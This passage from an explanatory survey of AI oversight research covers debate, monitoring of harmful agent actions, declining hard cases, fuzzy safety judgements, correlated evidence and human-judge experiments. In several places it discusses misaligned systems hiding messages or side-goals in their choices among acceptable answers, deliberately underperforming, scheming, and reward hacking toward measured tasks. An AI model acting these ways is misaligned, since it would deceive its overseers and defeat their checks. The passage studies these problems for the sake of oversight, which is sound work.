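| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the overseers' scores added at most 1.2 percentage points to the problems solved, or about four problems. They seem to have helped more in a text-based game with moral choices. At a target of 15 per cent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent and the agent's reward stayed about the same, at 55.5 points. A random mix would have earned about 46. (The rewards varied a good deal between runs.)

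The update also needs someone to find out whether each action did harm. The experimenters knew which patches had planted flaws, but an overseer may not. Overman and Bayati show that delays and random errors in the observed loss have little effect in the long run. Systematic errors are worse, because if the overseer misses half of all harmful actions, the method can hold the observed rate at 5 per cent while the true rate is 10 per cent. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A target of one in 10,000 still allows about 100 harmful actions in a million.

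### Declining to answer

A system can also reduce its error rate by declining cases it is unsure about. Suppose it is wrong on 40 per cent of the 50 hardest contracts in every 1,000, and on 1 per cent of the rest. If it answers everything, its error rate is about 3 per cent. If it declines the 50 hardest, its error rate on the rest is 1 per cent.

When the system declines a contract, however, the overseer has no answer to judge. UK AISI points out that training then loses the responses to these difficult inputs. The system would remain as bad at them as before, and if a new client brought mostly hard contracts, the system would have to decline most of the work. Debate may have the same problem. Buhl and colleagues expect prover-estimator debate to return no answer when a question has no stable argument, which would be safe but would teach the system nothing about that question.

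Asking for help avoids this loss because the mentor labels exactly the cases the agent finds unfamiliar. This works only while there is a mentor who can handle those cases.

UK AISI asks whether an oversight method could decline unsafe questions and still keep the total loss bounded, and it knows of no earlier work on this. A precise version of the question would have to set a penalty for declining. Without one, a system that never answers incurs no loss. If the penalty is a tenth of the loss from an error, the system should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 10 per cent, which requires it to estimate that chance well. The penalty would also have to reflect the information the learner loses by never seeing a verdict.

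### When many answers pass

Even with an error rate of zero, the system would have some freedom. If each of 1,000 contracts has 16 equally acceptable drafts, the system can pick any of them and still receive a verdict of "acceptable". Each choice can carry four bits of information, or 4,000 bits in all. The error count in the safety case sketch doesn't include these choices, because all the drafts are acceptable.

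A misaligned system could give sound advice in every case and still use its choices among good answers to pursue another goal over many cases. Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*. They aim to keep those choices from serving any such goal, without losing much of the quality that the overseer can see.

There are two proposed ways to define precisely what it means for a system to randomise over side-objectives. One supposes the system has a secret reward function and limits its chance of scoring highly on it. The other supposes the system wants to hide a message in its answers and limits how much information they can carry. The second roughly implies the first and doesn't refer to any particular secret goal. Neither has become an agreed definition, and UK AISI still describes the aim as making a system randomise over side-objectives "in a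 sense to be formalized by the method".

Choosing at random among all good answers would solve the problem in principle, but Pfau and Irving expect this to be intractable in most cases. Approximations can also add the wrong kind of randomness, such as random variable names, which make a program look more varied without making it safer. Another idea is to accept only answers whose text produces a particular value under a hash function, which turns any text into a number that is hard to predict. But UK AISI notes that a system could reword an answer until it passed, without changing the content.

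Pfau and Irving propose a game instead. Bob secretly picks a test that labels some answers "evil", and Alice then gives an answer. Alice wins if the test doesn't flag her answer. Bob wins if the test flags it and he can produce an answer of similar quality that isn't flagged. When answers are either acceptable or unacceptable and both players have unlimited computing power, Alice's equilibrium strategy is to choose uniformly among all the acceptable answers. With 16 acceptable drafts, Bob flags one at random and wins one time in 16.

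To show that this makes Alice's answers safer, Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one of similar visible quality near it. They conclude that at least half of her answers are then good. This conclusion requires each bad answer to have a different good neighbour. If 15 bad drafts were all near the same good one, a uniform choice among the 16 would be bad 15 times in 16.

Even one half is a modest goal, and a commenter on the post argues that the game could make matters worse. If Bob's tests can also flag good behaviour, an Alice who would always have behaved well has to misbehave some of the time to avoid losing. One reply is that it may be enough to stop harmful choices in different cases from serving the same goal. That might work if harm requires many coordinated choices, but not if one is enough. The commenter would rather penalise answers that differ from what a person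 would have written. The reply is that this needs a supply of capable people and may limit the system to their level.

UK AISI also asks whether someone could prove that a system picks arbitrarily among equally good answers. If developers instead restrict the system's freedom to choose, they need to know how much it has. A system that deliberately underperformed could make good answers seem scarcer than they are, and developers would then restrict its freedom too little.

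## Judgements without an agreed standard

A lawyer can call 16 drafts equally acceptable only if it is clear what makes a draft acceptable. Suppose instead that ten lawyers read clause 612, which lets the supplier leave on "reasonable notice". Six approve it and four reject it. All ten have read it correctly, but they disagree about how a court would interpret the phrase and how much risk the client should accept.

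In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an oracle whose answers vary would pass this clause with 60 per cent probability. The model represents one lawyer who wavers in the same way as ten lawyers with settled, opposing views. A random draw imitates the behaviour of the wavering lawyer, but with the ten it determines whose opinion counts for this contract.

Most of the formal models assume that every question has a correct answer, that people answer small questions correctly, and that these answers combine by a known rule, such as the multiplication in the contract example.

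### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that these assumptions fail for judging whether a new AI system is safe. They imagine a series of AI agents, each helping with safety research on its successor. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They assume the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves, and ask what could still go wrong.

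A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to write down how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement of it is also systematically flawed, as it can be when people decide what a set of experiments implies about a system that nobody has deployed yet.

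This definition is informal and doesn't specify how often people must be wrong, or over which range of cases. It also presupposes that each case has a correct answer. That fits scheming, because an agent either has a hidden goal or doesn't, but it fits "reasonable notice" less well, because there may be no correct answer for the four dissenting lawyers to have missed.

Science has often recovered from flawed judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led the field to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think that safety research can't rely on this kind of correction, because the first clear sign of a mistaken assessment could be a catastrophe.

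Training on human approval also changes which errors remain. Suppose a research agent makes 100 errors that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time and 100 that they catch 10 per cent of the time. Review leaves 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second. If the same reviewers checked again with the same catch rates, they would find only 18 per cent of the remaining errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to have a similar effect, because it rewards whatever reviewers accept. They also expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the system under test that it is being tested.

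Oversight methods such as debate try to avoid hard judgements by breaking them into easier ones, but some of the parts may be fuzzy too. For example, part of a safety assessment might be judging how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next agent. The lawyers have the same difficulty with clause 612. They can look up the notice period and the industry custom, but they still have to decide whether a shorter period than usual is reasonable here. In a debate about a long computation, the disagreement shrinks to a single step that the judge can check, but nothing guarantees that a disagreement about relevance will shrink this way. Bowkis and colleagues think that splitting a task still helps if people judge each part better than they would judge the whole, and they leave open whether this is true of safety research.

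### Ten studies and one shared assumption

Combining the parts can fail even when every part is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how language models behave.

Suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each independent result doubles the odds that the agent is safe. Ten of them multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, so someone who started at even odds should now be 99.9 per cent sure. But if all ten results follow from the one shared assumption, the other nine add no evidence to the first, and the odds are only 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent.

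Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that all ten studies favour safety. If their shared assumption is true, each study independently has an 80 per cent chance of favouring safety when the agent is safe and a 40 per cent chance when it is unsafe. If the assumption is false, every study favours safety whether or not the agent is safe.

| Chance that the assumption is false | Odds that the agent is safe | Probability |
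|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 98 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 10% | 2 to 1 | 66% |

A 1 per cent doubt about the assumption makes almost no difference to any single study, which still favours safety by 1.98 to 1. But a judge who assessed each study correctly and multiplied the results would get about 900 to 1, when the correct odds are 12 to 1. If 20 studies all favoured safety, the correct odds would fall to about 2 to 1. About four of 20 valid studies of a safe agent should have gone the other way, so complete agreement suggests that the assumption is false.

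Checking the studies in pairs might not reveal the problem. Suppose there are four equally likely cases: all three studies are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. Each study is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

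A Bayesian network can represent such dependence. Without structure, describing ten yes-or-no results takes 1,023 probabilities for a safe agent and another 1,023 for an unsafe one. With the shared assumption as a variable, the example needs only three numbers. Bowkis and colleagues mention a proposal to use these networks in safety cases. But the network helps only if someone has thought of the assumption, and some assumptions that studies share will be unknown.

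They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check thoroughly. The new studies would score higher the better a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. This would reduce the number of results to combine. But new studies that repeated a false shared assumption would also score well, since the original conclusions depend on it.

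UK AISI lists the independence of evidence as a separate open problem. It asks how to recognise independence in practice, and whether oversight methods could be applied to that question first. But a debate about whether ten studies are independent would need its own evidence.

### Agents that do research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that agents' performance can differ between crisp and fuzzy work. The researchers gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. People who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

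The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside a model, found none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. A repeat of one experiment, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

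The AI reviewers had raised many of the faults that the human reviewers found most serious, but they listed these faults among minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality, because both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions. The reviewers also caught the faults, so the study is evidence that agents lack judgement, but not that their errors go undetected.

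Human reviewers do not share a precise standard either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A system that perfectly reproduced one committee's decisions would therefore have disagreed with the other committee just as often.

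### How human judges behave

To test whether people answer small questions correctly, an experiment needs questions whose right answers are known. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It requires a model that is more capable than the participants on some task but less capable than experts. The participants use the model without help from experts, and the researchers then compare the participants' answers with the experts' to judge how well the participants did.

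Participants using the chatbot did better than either the participants or the chatbot alone, but they scored 75 per cent on the exam questions, well below the estimated 90 per cent for experts. When the participants' pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time.

Two choices by Bowman and colleagues helped this result. They excluded one of the five participants on each of the two tasks because that person had beaten the chatbot without help, and they revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do in real oversight.

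Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer an exam question correctly if they had more than one exchange with the chatbot. They suspect that part of the gain comes from a simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting the chatbot's answer. Suppose a participant knows half the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives her 62.5 per cent. If the chatbot has a 65 per cent chance of being right on any question, the strategy gives her 82.5 per cent. This is higher than either her own score or the chatbot's, even though she never judges whether the chatbot is right. If the chatbot correctly answered every question she knows, the strategy would do no better than the chatbot alone.

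Early experiments on debate, including those of Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate did better. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. But the advisers in these experiments argued for the correct answer only half the time, so a judge who always trusted them would score only 50 per cent. Always trusting a system that is right 75 per cent of the time would score 75 per cent, which is much harder to beat.

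Recchia and colleagues tested this harder case in two studies. Each question had two possible answers and concerned law, medicine or Lojban, an artificial language. Participants in the second study knew that most but not all of the AI's answers were right.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192, recruited online | 106 freelancers |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| Everyone received | A conversation with the AI | The AI's written answer and about 20 minutes for web research |
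| Half also received | AI-written arguments for both answers | AI-written questions to guide their research |
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy without the extra help | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy with the extra help | 73% | 73% |

The extra help made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either study. In the first, participants' average accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, which was still significantly below the AI's own. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by about 4.5 on average when that answer was right, and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. People who had read arguments for both answers moved less towards the AI's answer. They were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, which is some support for debate.

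In the first study, each of the 192 participants had one question on which the AI's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants found contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Looking for contradictions would not expose an AI system that made a consistent mistake.

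In the second study, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Among the first 67 participants, those with the guiding questions did slightly worse than the others (72 against 74 per cent, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus per correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong answers. A separate group of ten who researched without seeing an AI answer scored 73 per cent, and two of them did better than all 106 main-study participants.

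These results come from studies that used simple forms of help, two-option questions, and the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Experts also thought only about 40 per cent of the guiding questions were useful. The studies therefore don't show that debate fails with human judges. Recchia and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they knew of no published method that, with human judges, had beaten plain consultation of a modern frontier model.

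Confirmation bias is hard to represent in the formal models because an oracle's answer depends only on the question. A lawyer's verdict on clause 612 may also depend on whether she knows that the system approved it. We could include the system's approval in the question. Her answers would then be correct by definition, but the system could change them by changing what it told her. UK AISI notes that such biases are highly correlated between judges and over time, and asks whether a debate could let one side block questions that exploit a known bias.

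### Honest answers and correct ones

Perhaps an oversight method should guarantee less than a correct answer. UK AISI points out that the theorems on prover-estimator debate guarantee nothing for problems without a perfect answer, so the debate could return anything. It would like a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that debate would at least return the system's real best guess. Such a definition might also reduce the stability and computing power that the theorems require.

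UK AISI offers a first attempt at defining honesty. Roughly, a system is honest if no small circuit with access to its abilities can distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. The reasoning seems to be that if a simple test could find the errors, the system could have used that test to give better answers.

Suppose a system approves 100 contracts, of which 30 are unsound. If 25 of the unsound ones and only five of the others contain an uncapped indemnity, a test for that term finds most of the errors. The system could easily have done better, so its approvals were not its best guesses. But if the 30 are unsound only because of a court ruling that nobody could have predicted, no such test exists, and the system is honest even though 30 of its approvals were wrong.

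The definition works poorly for systems that can estimate their own uncertainty. Suppose a system always gives its best guess and is right on 49 of 50 easy questions and 30 of 50 hard ones. Of its 21 errors, 20 are on hard questions, so a test based only on difficulty separates its right answers from its wrong ones quite well, and the definition, read literally, classifies the system as dishonest.

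The system would avoid the problem by stating probabilities. If it gives 98 per cent for the easy questions and 60 per cent for the hard ones, a test based on difficulty cannot distinguish the true answers from random draws from those probabilities. This property is called outcome indistinguishability, and UK AISI suggests it as a goal for Bayesian methods of oversight, such as one by Bengio and colleagues (2025). Exact reasoning is not a realistic goal for these methods, because even basic Bayesian inference on a moderately sized network can take exponential time. UK AISI also asks whether these methods would need less independence between pieces of evidence than debate does.

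Both versions still refer to a correct answer. They cover questions that are too hard for the system, but they don't apply to "reasonable notice" if there is no fact about what is reasonable. A definition could instead compare what the system reports with what it believes. Applying it would require finding out what the system believes, which is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

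### The cost of reaching agreement

Another approach is to start from disagreement and work out how much communication is needed to end it. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some AI, with M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents have different information and exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates of each objective differ by at most ε.

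This builds on Aumann's theorem that two rational people who start from the same prior beliefs must come to agree. Scott Aaronson later showed that they can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many possible states there are. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,000 messages, ignoring constants.

A person and an AI system probably won't have the same prior, so Nayebi drops that assumption. For two agents and one objective, the number of messages is then at most of order

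D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states. The second term is 40,000 in the example. But if each of 1,000 clauses can be sound or faulty, D is 2^1000. In the proof, agents who still disagree keep sending messages that let someone rule out states. After enough of these steps, some common prior fits everything they believe, and Aaronson's method does the rest.

This is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that a large D makes agreement slow. Nayebi's lower bound depends on the number of people and objectives. It states that some problems require at least on the order of

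M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. In the example behind it, each agent has a private number and all of them need to know the total. Nayebi proves that any two agents must exchange about log₂(1/ε) bits, then multiplies by the number of pairs. For 100 agents and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 33,000 bits per objective.

The N² looks doubtful, because one message can serve many pairs. The first agent could send a rounded number to the second, which adds its own and passes the sum on. The last agent can then send the total back along the line. This takes 198 messages of 19 bits, or fewer than 3,800 bits, and the gap widens as the group grows. A bound proportional to M × N should still hold, since every agent has to reveal something about every objective. Even that can mean a lot of communication when there are very many objectives, although the proof assumes that they are unrelated. Objectives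 with a lot in common might require less.

A slow exchange also doesn't prove that a problem is hard. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that a procedure modelled on Aumann's can use arbitrarily many bits in games where little communication is enough.

In a follow-up, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi concludes from the lower bound that designers should settle on a small set of values. The proposed agent has five separate objectives, including deference to people, truthfulness and keeping its off switch accessible, and the safety objectives always outweigh its task. Designers would still have to learn from data what counts as truthful or deferential, so some fuzzy judgement remains.

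The agreement model also leaves out disagreement that persists when everyone knows the facts. All the agents estimate the same objective, so they would agree if they knew the true state of the world. But the ten lawyers might know every relevant fact about clause 612 and still disagree, because some would accept a risk for the client that others would not.

### What better definitions could settle

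There is some reason to expect that better definitions will resolve more of these difficulties. The earlier models turned several vague worries into quantities, such as the number of misspecified rounds or the share of answers that can change without affecting a robust computation. Conflicts between people's values can be quantified too. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) gives each person in a population a separate value function and measures how faithfully a learned reward represents them all. Its central claim is that no training method can represent the full diversity of human values, stay computationally tractable and resist manipulation all at once.

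If one person values a policy at 1 and another values it at 0, any single score is at least 0.5 away from one of those values. More data or computing power can't change this. The designers have to either decide whose disagreement to accept or let the system behave differently for different people.

Fuzzy judgement can also be measured in some cases. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge but others can't, or finished research too recent for a model to have learned about. In both cases the experimenters know the answer, so they can test whether an oversight method improves the judgement of people who don't. It is a further assumption that the method would also work on questions that no expert can answer.

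The opposing view is that any standard fixed in advance will leave something out. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that combining many people's preferences into one reward forces incompatible values onto a common scale, and that the result goes out of date. Training contributes to this because it produces outputs unlike any that people had judged when they set the standard.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a related argument with a model from economics. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. Suppose an AI system can divide ten hours between making a contract clear and looking for hidden risks. If the firm scores only clarity, the system does best by spending all ten hours on it. If the firm scored hidden risks as well, the system would still neglect any quality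 left unscored. This depends on the qualities competing for time. If looking for risks also made the contract clearer, the system would have a reason to do both.

These arguments are strongest against a standard that never changes. An overseer who keeps judging new cases can respond to what appears during training, if she notices it and judges it well. Contracts work similarly. The parties write "reasonable notice" because they can't foresee every circumstance, and they leave a court to decide later what it requires. A formal model could treat the court as an oracle and count how often anyone has to consult it, without defining "reasonable" in advance. This works for contracts because the court has the authority to settle what the clause requires, but no one has that kind of authority over whether an agent is scheming.
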